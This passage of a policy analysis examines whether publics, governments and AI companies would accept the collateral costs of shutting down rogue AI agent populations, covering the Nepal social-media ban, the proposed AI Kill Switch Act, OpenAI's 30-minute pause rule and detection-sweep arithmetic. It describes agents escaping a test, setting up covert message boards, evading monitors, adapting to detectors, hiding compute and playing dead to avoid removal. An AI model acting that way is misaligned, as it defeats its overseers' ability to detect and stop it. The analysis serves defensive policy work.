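Nepal shows how quickly that resistance can build. On September 4, 2025, the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered with the authorities. On September 8, young people held large protests in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed at least 19. The government lifted the ban that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament and other government buildings. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

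The ban was only one cause of this. Many protesters were already furious about corruption and politicians' children showing off their wealth online, and the killings greatly escalated the protests. But the ban gave people with different grievances a common one, and it took away something they used every day. A huge number of Nepalis also work abroad, and their families relied on the blocked apps to call them.

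Nepal's ban didn't protect people from any danger, and many saw it as censorship. A government fighting rogue AI could point to a real threat, but if people didn't believe it, they might also see a block on the same apps as censorship.

Nepal is also only one case, and an extreme one. Iran's government kept the internet shut down for 88 days in 2026 without falling. But the length of a shutdown under an authoritarian government is weak evidence of public tolerance, because a government willing to use enough force can keep a measure in place long after the public has demanded its end.

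### What seems to move tolerance

Five influences stand out from this evidence, but some have much better support than others.

| Influence | Likely effect | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | People accept more when they feel personally at risk | Surveys in 15 countries | Good for disease; untested for AI |
| Duration | Tolerance falls over time, then may level off | Attitudes and reported behaviour during COVID-19 | Good for costly measures |
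| Who pays | People accept less when the loss falls on them | Lower willingness among poorer people; opposition to local data centres | Moderate |
| Trust in the authority | People accept more from a government they trust | Comparisons of European regions; Nepal is consistent | Moderate |
| A visible end date | People accept more if the measure ends when they expect | One survey in Italy | Weak |

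Public tolerance for a shutdown could run out sooner if the shutdown is working than if it is failing. Suppose the attacks stop within a week. People would feel safer while their losses from the shutdown kept growing, and many would ask why it was still going on. Officials might know that dormant copies of the AI could restart, but voters rarely reward officials for preventing harm they never see.

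The evidence on who bears the losses is harder to interpret. Poorer people may have had reasons other than money for being less willing to trade away freedoms, and the polls on data centres are about new buildings. The most direct evidence is the resistance to culls. Some Florida homeowners accepted losing their citrus trees but fought for years over compensation. Compensation in an AI emergency would also have to reach people whose losses are hard to document, such as freelancers who missed a deadline.

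Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) found in *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* that after European governments imposed restrictions, people cut non-essential trips more in regions where trust in politicians had been higher before the pandemic. Those regions may have differed in other ways, such as how many people could work from home, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

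If trust does matter, the United States would be at a disadvantage. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The government might not be much more credible. Labow reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it. Many Americans already doubt the people who would announce that a company's AI had escaped and that customers must go without their accounts. Evidence from an independent laboratory or a foreign government might persuade more of them.

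The evidence for end dates comes from a survey of Italians in March 2020. *Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy*, by Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, reports how people said they would respond if the government extended the lockdown. Those presented with a longer extension than they had expected were less willing to isolate themselves further. This suggests that announcing two weeks and then adding two more could be worse than announcing four at the start. But the extensions were hypothetical, and the survey measured the effect of an unexpectedly long extension rather than the effect of having an end date at all.

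Officials may also be unable to give an honest end date, since they might not know how long the search for hidden copies would take. They could instead promise to review the shutdown every three days and publish the condition for lifting it, such as finding no active copies in two consecutive searches. No study has tested whether a review date reassures people as much as an end date.

### An experiment that would measure tolerance

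Researchers could learn much more by asking about specific losses. In a factorial survey experiment, each participant reads an invented situation in which researchers choose every important detail at random. With enough participants, researchers can estimate the effect of each detail separately.

The experiment could vary four things:

| Detail | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Service lost | AI chatbots and agents; small businesses' websites; online banking; home internet |
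| Length | 1, 3, 7, 14 or 30 days |
| Error rate | 0.5%, 5% or 100% of innocent users lose the service |
| Threat | Agents steal from a few thousand people; agents disrupt hospitals; experts see a 10% chance of mass deaths |

An error rate of 100% means a complete shutdown, which covers cases where a provider can't tell rogue agents from customers. One participant might read that rogue agents have disrupted several hospitals, that banks will close online accounts for seven days, and that 5% of innocent customers will lose access. The researchers would then ask whether the authorities should go ahead, and how soon they should stop.

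There are 180 possible combinations (4 × 5 × 3 × 3). If 3,000 people each judged six of them, every combination would receive about 100 answers and every length of shutdown about 3,600. The margin of error for each length would be a little under two percentage points if the answers were independent, but somewhat larger in practice because one person's six answers tend to be alike.

The results could give a rough limit in days. Let s be the percentage who support a very short loss of a service with few errors and the mildest threat, t the points that a worse threat adds, e the points that a higher error rate takes away, and b the points lost with each extra day. If support falls in a straight line, it drops to half after:

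days = (s + t − e − 50) / b

As an invented example, suppose 70% of people support a brief loss of online banking, a 5% error rate lowers support by 10 percentage points, and each day lowers it by one more. Support would fall to 50% after 10 days. If disrupted hospitals raised support by 15 points, it would take 25 days to fall that far. The real decline may not be a straight line, since willingness levelled off during the pandemic. The researchers could check this by plotting support at each of the five lengths.

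The wording of the error rate needs particular care. The aggressive detector in the earlier example suspended one in every 200 innocent customers, yet about 99 of every 100 customers it suspended were innocent. The second description sounds far worse. Researchers could give each version to half the participants and compare the answers. If the difference is large, public support in a real emergency might depend on which number reporters use.

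Participants should also be told whether they are among the people cut off. Someone who reads that 5% of customers will lose their accounts may assume they will be other people. Telling a random half that they would lose their own accounts would help show how much support depends on other people being the ones who lose access. Other versions could add compensation, a promised end date or a different authority giving the order. To test how people react to a broken promise, the researchers could announce later in the survey that the cutoff will last longer than promised, then ask again whether participants support it.

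A measure might not last even with majority support. One with 60% support and a few furious opponents could be harder to sustain than one that most people mildly dislike. The crowds in Nepal were a small share of the population, and the ban still ended within days. The survey should therefore ask opponents whether they would just grumble, join a protest or illegally get round the restriction.

The main weakness of asking people to imagine a month without online banking is that they do so in a few seconds, so they may overestimate their patience or underestimate how well they would adapt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed a similar problem by requiring some participants to give up Facebook to receive their payment. Researchers could pay volunteers to go without AI tools for two weeks and ask them each evening what they would need to continue. That would measure fatigue day by day, though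 only among people willing to take part and only for services they can safely lose.

Accidental outages create conditions similar to those researchers could not ethically impose, such as cutting off a town's banks. A team with questions ready could survey the affected customers within hours, then compare them with similar people elsewhere who kept their service. It could describe the same rogue AI emergency to both groups and ask how many more days without the service they would accept.

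## How much disruption governments and AI companies would accept

Officials or company executives would decide whether to start a shutdown, though the public could object. No government has yet fought a rogue AI population, so the closest evidence of how officials would act comes from exercises in which experienced people simulated such a fight.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Smith and colleagues recruited 50 players: seven current or former senior US officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience. In each two-hour session, players acted as National Security Council members and worked out what to advise the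 president.

At the start, an unknown attacker had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

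All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but they doubted that the government could shut down so many at once and asked for ways to stop only the riskiest ones. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list is a poor guide for a targeted measure because it covers the services the country most needs, which may not be the ones the agents could most easily break into.

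The players also did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and they asked for estimates. Without such estimates, nobody could tell whether a shutdown would do less harm than the agents.

Even so, players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, including preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. If real officials reacted the same way, a government would accept the most collateral damage in the first few days, when it knew least about the threat.

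The right response also depended on who had attacked. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but stopping a rogue AI would require China's help to lock down networks. The players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials might therefore disconnect a data centre's innocent tenants before anyone had established that a rogue AI was involved.

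Once the players knew they faced rogue agents, their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some also wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others objected that people might destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery.

Exercises like these can show what officials would ask for and what they would find missing, but not how many days of disruption a real president would accept. The players lost nothing by recommending a shutdown and faced no complaints from hospitals or airlines. The scenario began with deaths, so the results may not apply to agents that mostly steal money. It also raised the possibility of shutting down digital systems, which may have made players more likely to suggest it. Four groups is also a small sample. If only half of all such groups would want a shutdown, there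 would still be a one in 16 chance that all four did.

### A shutdown by export order

The US government has already caused one broad AI shutdown, though not because of a rogue AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were unusually good at hacking. In response, Anthropic suspended access for all customers until July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

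An order aimed at foreigners also cut American customers off from a service, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart at short notice. Officials may have accepted that loss in advance or failed to foresee it. The restriction lasted weeks at most, and customers could still use other models, so either way it is weak evidence that the government would tolerate a longer or wider shutdown.

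### What the US bills would allow

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a law designed for such cases. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office objects that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off particular users or shut a model down completely.

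Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- The model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
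- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires anyone to have been harmed, so the government could act early. But the $100 million threshold is low compared with the cost of a shutdown. By rough estimates, closing Anthropic's services for one day could cost users $111 million to $444 million. A shutdown could still be worthwhile if it prevented much greater damage later, but the secretary would have to estimate that damage, because the damage already done would not justify the cost.

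The bill gives some weight to collateral harm. When writing rules on what shutdown abilities companies must have, the secretary must consider whether using them could disrupt critical infrastructure. The rules must also take into account gentler options, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. An emergency order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm to customers before issuing one. Lieu describes the approach as restricting a model first and shutting it down only if lesser restrictions won't work, but the bill's text would let the secretary order a full shutdown immediately if that was proportionate.

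Customers would also have little say afterwards. The company would have to tell them about the order where practicable, but only the company could appeal under the bill's procedure. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown would continue in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill provides no compensation for businesses that lose a service, and the secretary would not have to estimate their losses in the report to Congress.

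A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the fine to a complete shutdown. But the government could also sue, and few executives would want to defend in court a decision to leave a dangerous model running.

The bill covers less than its sponsors suggest. It applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not sell. The attack also began during a test, and lawyers could argue about whether the bill's exemption for structured testing still applied once the agents had escaped. The secretary could widen some definitions by rule.

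Lieu has also acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A company also could not obey an order to stop copies that had escaped to other people's machines, so if a rogue AI had spread this way, the bill would mainly let the government shut down the original model.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would do much less collateral damage because it leaves the decision to whoever runs a network. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on September 9, 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance on finding AI agents, checking who runs them and revoking their access, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply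 these safeguards when they buy and use agents.

The sponsors don't describe a minimum level of harm or a government power to order a shutdown. An organisation could cut off one agent as soon as it exceeded its permissions, and would suffer most of the damage from a mistake. That gives it a good reason to be careful, but less reason to act when an agent on its network is harming someone else.

Representative Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on September 24. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, Targeted News Service reports. Having a switch doesn't settle who may use it or how much harm would justify using it, which are the harder questions for anyone who depends on the model.

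The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September, as Hall noted, although Lieu had called for Congress to pass it this year. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass the three bills by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Britain's existing emergency powers

The UK government has rejected a kill switch. In an emergency, it would have to rely on companies' cooperation or on broader laws such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. That act lets ministers issue temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, health services, or supplies of money, food or energy.

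The regulations must be in due proportion to the emergency, so ministers would have to consider collateral costs, at least in general terms. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, so ministers would have to defend a long shutdown repeatedly. But the act does not require AI companies to build a way to shut down a model before an emergency, so ministers might have the legal power to order a shutdown that nobody was ready to carry out.

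### What a company would lose by stopping

A company could stop its own model without waiting for a law, but Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "not aligned to use a kill switch", even when building one is trivial, because a shutdown would hurt the company competitively and disrupt its operations.

For an official, a shutdown was worthwhile when p × L, the probability of a real threat times the harm it would do, exceeded the collateral cost. If a company expects to pay for a share h of that harm, would itself lose K from a shutdown and cares only about money, it will order one when:

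h × p × L > K

A three-day shutdown that removed the earlier 10% chance of $20 billion in harm would prevent $2 billion in harm on average. A company with Anthropic's revenue would take in about $555 million over those three days, and its users might lose between $333 million and $1.3 billion. The shutdown would be worthwhile for society even if users lost $1.3 billion. But a company that lost all three days' revenue would gain only if it expected to pay for more than 28% of the harm.

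The actual loss of revenue could be smaller at first, because many subscribers pay in advance. Losing customers permanently would be worse. If 2% of that company's revenue moved permanently to rivals, it would lose about $1.35 billion a year. This risk may be the strongest reason for a company not to act alone. A government order that applied to every similar model would remove some of the risk, because customers couldn't switch to a similar model.

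A company may also be too quick to withdraw a service that earns it little, such as a free tool that millions of people rely on, because its own loss, K, excludes most of what users lose.

Liability makes a company expect to pay for a larger share of the harm it causes. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case could encourage other companies to act on early warnings, because a record of ignored alerts would look bad in court. But nobody yet knows whether courts will make developers pay for such harm, or for how much of it.

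A court can't collect more than a company has, so a small developer might ignore a risk of $20 billion that a large one would take seriously. Liability also works only if victims can trace the agents to a developer. Unless the law also penalised poor monitoring, a company might be tempted to monitor its models less closely so that it had fewer warnings to explain later.

Some supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that safety controls would pay for themselves. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers their competitors can't. This is plausible, and some companies already sell such controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session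 or agent, or a whole company's account. But Beall's argument doesn't address Vermeer's, which is about using a switch rather than having one. Customers may want an agent to have an off switch and still leave a supplier that uses it too often.

OpenAI has accepted some disruption to its own work. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. By late August it had still not started its largest planned training run. OpenAI says this involved "significant cost and delays", though it gives no figure. Delaying future products can be expensive in a competitive industry, but the pause didn't take away any product that people already used. It therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would switch off ChatGPT over a similar threat.

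### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed its default response when staff cannot tell whether a threat is real. Its monitoring system reads the models' written reasoning and pages researchers and security engineers when it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

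A responder who is unsure now has to stop the work. Previously, the work could continue until somebody found a reason to stop it. This change makes missed threats less likely and unnecessary pauses more likely, even if the detector and the responders are no more accurate than before.

Suppose the system sends 100 severe alerts, of which 10 are real. Within 30 minutes, responders correctly classify 60% of the real alerts and 60% of the false ones. They can't decide about the other 40, four of which are real.

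| Rule | Real threats left running | False alarms that cause a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless responders confirm the threat | 4 | 0 |
| Pause unless responders rule it out within 30 minutes | 0 | 36 |
| Pause automatically at every alert | 0 | 90 |

Switching from the first rule to the second stops four more real threats and causes 36 more unnecessary pauses, or nine for each extra threat stopped. The switch is worthwhile if missing a real threat does more than nine times the harm of an unnecessary pause.

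For an internal test, an unnecessary pause might waste a few hours of computing, so OpenAI's rule seems easy to justify. A pause that cut off paying customers would do far more harm, and the company might then need a narrower pause or stronger evidence. The rule refers only to pausing "the relevant activity", which gives responders some room to stop one agent or one test instead of a whole model.

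The rule might have helped in July. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But on-call staff had already looked at suspicious activity in late June and seen no need to stop the test. Even under the new rule, they might have wrongly declared the alert a false alarm and let the test continue.

Repeated false alarms could lead staff to dismiss real alerts more often, particularly if colleagues complain about the delays. OpenAI could check for this by having other staff review a sample of dismissed alerts and count how many were real.

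The rule also has no effect on threats that the monitoring system misses. In tests of Anthropic's monitoring, 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped detection in all 10 trials, and the system caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Anthropic has concentrated more on measuring and improving detection than on automatic shutdowns. Better detection is necessary, but so are automatic shutdowns, because an alert does little if the company keeps the agents running.

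When a company restarts a paused test also matters. OpenAI's staff discovered a security problem in early July, after the agents overloaded a shared package store and knocked it offline. The staff blocked one route, rebuilt the store and resumed testing without understanding how the agents had been communicating. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A company could go further and keep a test paused until someone explains the cause of the alert, but each unexplained false alarm would then cause a much longer delay.

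AI agents can also do a lot in 30 minutes. During the Hugging Face incident, they exchanged an average of more than 200 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI eventually aims to have fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. In the invented example, pausing at every alert would stop the 10 real threats up to 30 minutes sooner, but would cause 54 more unnecessary pauses than the present rule. That could be worthwhile for research, where staff can restart a test after checking it, but riskier for a system that hospitals rely on.

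## Whether reluctance lets rogue populations entrench

OpenAI's default pause reduces hesitation inside one company. Removing a rogue population from many companies' machines would take repeated action by people who each had a reason to hold back. The population might then become permanent even though the means to remove it existed. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Drastic measures hurt innocent people, so officials and companies delay or weaken them.
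2. Meanwhile, the population grows and becomes harder to separate from lawful activity.
3. Removing it therefore costs more than it would have at the start.
4. The public and its leaders never become willing to pay that much.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), an essay about AI agents that can copy themselves and adapt, made an early version of this argument. It argued that eradicating such agents would cost far too much, because a population "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". It said people could probably stop early, incompetent agents that disrupted society, but estimated a 60% chance of an irreversible loss of control once agents could hide and resist shutdown.

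*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws on METR's 2024 work to describe agents that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Barnett rates the release of such agents as "almost impossible" to reverse, but also expects that some could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. These are judgments, but simple arithmetic can test parts of the argument.

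### How much each sweep has to remove

Suppose a provider regularly runs a detector over all its accounts and suspends the ones it flags. Call each round a sweep. If the population doubles every d days, and a sweep every t days removes a fraction f of it, the population shrinks only when:

(1 − f) × 2^(t/d) < 1

A population that doubles every 10 days grows by about 62% in a week, so a weekly sweep has to remove more than 38% of it to shrink it. In the earlier example of 10,000 rogue agents among 100 million accounts, the cautious detector catches 30% of them, so the population still grows by about 14% a week. The aggressive detector catches 60% and shrinks the population by about 35% a week.

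A weaker measure can therefore harm many people without stopping the rogue population from growing. A year of weekly sweeps with the cautious detector would wrongly suspend about 520,000 customers, slightly more than a single aggressive sweep would. The population would meanwhile grow to about 8 million, unless it ran out of money or machines first.

The aggressive detector would eliminate all 10,000 agents in about 22 sweeps. But each sweep wrongly suspends about 500,000 customers, so the campaign could cause up to 11 million wrongful suspensions.

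That total assumes that the detector wrongly flags different accounts each time. If it kept flagging the same customers, the provider could clear them once and exempt them from later sweeps, which would keep the total near 500,000. If the mistakes were random, clearing people would help very little, and about 10.4 million customers would still lose their accounts at some point. The real figure would probably fall in between, because some customers always look unusual and others change their habits. A rogue agent could also hijack a cleared account, so exemptions would have to expire.

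The results depend heavily on how fast the population grows:

| Doubling time | Share each weekly sweep must remove | With the cautious detector | With the aggressive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 62% | Grows 85% a week | Grows 6% a week |
| 10 days | 38% | Grows 14% a week | Shrinks 35% a week |
| 20 days | 22% | Shrinks 11% a week | Shrinks 49% a week |
| 40 days | 11% | Shrinks 21% a week | Shrinks 55% a week |

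Nobody knows which row is realistic, because nobody has observed a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. But the table shows why it helps to slow the agents' growth, for instance by making computing harder to buy. If the doubling time rose from 10 days to 20, the cautious detector could eliminate the 10,000 agents with about 810,000 wrongful suspensions, though this would take more than a year and a half.

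More frequent sweeps would do even better if each one caught a fresh 30% of the agents. With a doubling time of 10 days, daily sweeps with the cautious detector would then eliminate the population in about 33 days and wrongly suspend about 330,000 customers. But the agents' behaviour would change little from one day to the next, so the detector would mostly miss the same ones again. If a tenth of the population were undetectable to it, those agents would keep doubling no matter how often it ran. The figure of 22 sweeps for the aggressive detector also assumes that each sweep catches a fresh share of the agents.

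### The last hundred agents

The first 11 aggressive sweeps would cut the rogue population from 10,000 agents to fewer than 100. The provider would then need another 11 sweeps, and up to 5.5 million more wrongful suspensions, to remove the rest. The number of customers wrongly suspended for each agent caught would rise from about 83 in the first sweep to about 300,000 in the twentieth.

Pressure to stop would therefore be strongest when few agents were left. By then the attacks would have mostly ended, but the provider would still be suspending half a million customers a week to find the remaining agents. If it stopped with 100 left, they could grow back to 10,000 in 66 days. Making some restrictions permanent would avoid this, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do so unless the damage has been close to existential.

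Once only 100 agents remain, a provider could have investigators trace payments, stolen passwords and contacts with known copies instead of screening 100 million accounts again. This would spare most innocent customers, but it works only if the surviving agents have left a trail.

### What delay adds to the cost

If the provider waited four weeks before starting aggressive sweeps, 10,000 agents would become about 70,000. Each sweep removes the same share of the population whatever its size, so removing 70,000 agents would take only four or five more sweeps than removing 10,000, an increase of about 20%. Wrongful suspensions would also rise by about 20%, but the harm the agents do would be roughly seven times as great.

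Growth alone therefore doesn't make removal too damaging to carry out, which weakens the argument that reluctance leads to entrenchment. Delay is much more dangerous if the agents also adapt to become harder to detect. Suppose the aggressive detector's catch rate starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point a week. If sweeps begin immediately, the population drops to about 110 agents after 22 sweeps and then starts to grow again. If sweeps begin four weeks later, it never falls below about 3,600.

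In this example, the population entrenches when the detection rate falls below 38%, whatever its size at the time. More sweeps of the same kind can't remove it after that.

Detection is likely to get harder because agents that survive a sweep can pass on whatever helped them survive, and because lawful agents are becoming more common. Companies may also lose track of their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of agents that a company believes it has retired, but which keep running and whose actions still trace back to that company. A provider that investigated one might find a real customer with a good payment history and conclude that nothing was wrong.

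Removing rogue agents could also do more collateral damage as people come to rely on AI. Barnett expects that the most noticeable downsides of restricting AI will grow as it becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Barnett is discussing limits on AI development, but the same dependence would make it more disruptive to shut down a data centre where rogue agents were hiding. If rogue agents sold useful work cheaply, some of their customers might oppose removing them.

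Early action matters most against very capable agents. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a highly capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that the authorities can identify. Afterwards it may have backups in many places. Less capable agents can also be hard to remove if they have spread across cloud services and home devices.

### Whether the agents could hide their computers

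A rogue population could survive even very good account sweeps if it had its own hidden hardware. One way to find that hardware is to look for the electricity it uses. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether US power data could reveal secret clusters of AI chips. A cluster of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 households, so it would be very hard to hide on a home's electricity meter.

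It would stand out on most business meters too, because the chips run day and night. Parshall looked at measurements from 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, and only six had such a steady load.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, investigated the gaps, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

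Clusters are harder to find behind the meter of a large factory or office. Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. That would be expensive and intrusive, but a government could do it.

These findings cast doubt on the idea that hidden clusters are out of reach, but they apply to only some rogue agents. Parshall studied clusters large enough to help train a model, assumed that owners would already have to declare large groups of chips, and left out sites with their own power supply. Running a model takes fewer chips than training one. Eight H100s would still draw about 13 kilowatts, well above the 3.8 kilowatts at which Sacramento's utility has flagged customers, but a small model on a gaming computer would attract no attention. An agent renting servers in an ordinary data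 centre wouldn't stand out either, because data centres normally use a lot of electricity.

Even BC Hydro's success would not have been enough against software that copies itself. Cannabis farms don't double every 10 days, but a population of agents that did would recover from a one-time loss of 80% in a little over three weeks.

### Conficker, an infection that people learned to live with

People could have removed the Conficker worm but mostly tolerated it. It began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, and a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new domain names every day, so an industry group tried to register or block all the names before the worm's makers could use them.

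The group mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March 2009 let the makers reach some of the infected computers and install a new version. That version generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between computers. The makers then used the worm to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. They later abandoned the network.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the infection in 62 countries until September 2014, using records of infected computers that tried to contact the blocked names. Infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, when the worm had probably run out of vulnerable computers. They then fell slowly, at a median rate of 37% a year. After six years, nearly a million computers were still infected.

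Other counts differ. Dark Reading (2012) put the number of infected computers at about 6.5 million when the industry group neutralised the worm, and reported Microsoft's figure of 1.7 million for the end of 2011. But there is little doubt that the worm lasted, since the security company Trend Micro still ranked it among the world's most common malware nine years after it appeared.

Several countries set up national centres to help clean infected computers, usually by working with internet providers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Some providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth removing. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

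Computers infected with Conficker were also open to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also showed signs of Conficker. The overlap was 6% when they matched addresses day by day, still far more than they expected. Providers that considered only what Conficker itself was doing would have missed this risk. Tolerating Conficker may have seemed sensible because, as SecurityWeek noted two years after it appeared, the feared disaster had not happened.

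Finland has had a system for notifying and helping owners of infected computers since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low for years. One country's record can't prove that the system was the reason, but Asghari and colleagues take it as a sign that patient work gets results. They also recommend automatic security updates, which don't depend on an owner's willingness to act, including for people with unlicensed copies of Windows. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had a peak infection rate about 5.5 times as high as countries with little, after accounting for differences in technological development and the Windows versions in use.

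The Conficker worm supports the claim that people will live with an infection when removing it is tedious, but not the claim that removal takes more and more effort over time. After the peak, the number of infections fell every year without any great increase in effort, partly because people fixed or replaced their computers. Rogue agents might not decline in this way, because they could look for new flaws and earn money for more machines.

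### Why delay might correct itself

A larger population is easier to target accurately. With 10,000 rogue agents, only about 1.2% of the accounts that the aggressive detector flags are rogue. With a million, the figure is about 55% with the same detector. The provider would also have many more confirmed agents to learn from. An official who could not defend a sweep at 10,000 agents might therefore find it easy to defend 66 days later, when the population had grown to a million.

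Unfortunately, as the rogue population shrinks, a larger share of the customers suspended in each sweep are innocent. Officials might start sweeping when agents were common, stop when most of the suspended customers were innocent, and start again when the agents returned. The population would then persist without growing indefinitely. This seems more plausible than either quick eradication or endless growth, at least while the agents mainly steal money.

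Visible harm could also make people accept stronger measures. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders take no substantial steps until AI has done serious damage. The pandemic surveys support part of this idea, but American polls showed no obvious surge of alarm after the Hugging Face attack. An incident may have to hurt many ordinary people to change public opinion.

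If the authorities act only after major attacks, rogue agents might avoid causing one, and the agents that survive will tend to be those that steal small amounts and stay quiet. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* warns that selection could favour agents that play dead. Quiet agents would do less harm in the meantime, which makes tolerating them more reasonable, but they could save money and prepare backups for years.

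Waiting can reduce wrongful suspensions if the provider uses the time to improve its detector. Suppose that after four weeks the detector still catches 60% of agents but wrongly flags 0.1% of customers instead of 0.5%. Removing the 70,000 agents would then take 26 sweeps and cause about 2.6 million wrongful suspensions, compared with 11 million if the provider had acted immediately with the old detector. However, the agents would keep harming their victims during the delay.

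Although the cautious detector is too weak to remove the population by itself, the provider could make good use of it by running it every week while developing the better one. The population would then reach only about 17,000 instead of 70,000, though the extra sweeps would wrongly suspend about 40,000 customers.

Finally, leaving a small remnant may be the right decision. If the population doubles every 10 days, running the cautious detector every five days could hold it roughly steady while causing about 730,000 wrongful suspensions a year. At that rate, wrongful suspensions would take 15 years to reach the 11 million that eradication might cause. If 10,000 agents did little damage, a government could reasonably prefer to contain them, and the resulting entrenchment would not be due to timidity.

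The case for containment depends on the population staying small and the detector continuing to work. A remnant is much less dangerous if engineers have fixed the flaws it used and most sellers of computing power check their customers. Rogue agents may also struggle to get much computing power. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of it, although the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly.

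### Conditions that favour removal or entrenchment

| Condition | Removal is more likely if | Entrenchment is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Agents struggle to find money or vulnerable machines | The population doubles within days |
| Detection | Detectors improve faster than agents adapt | Each sweep misses the same agents |
| Harm | Early attacks alarm many people | Agents steal quietly or do useful work |
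| Cost of removal | Governments compensate those who lose out | Providers pay while other people benefit |
| End of the measure | Engineers have fixed the flaws the agents used | Surviving copies can return the same way |

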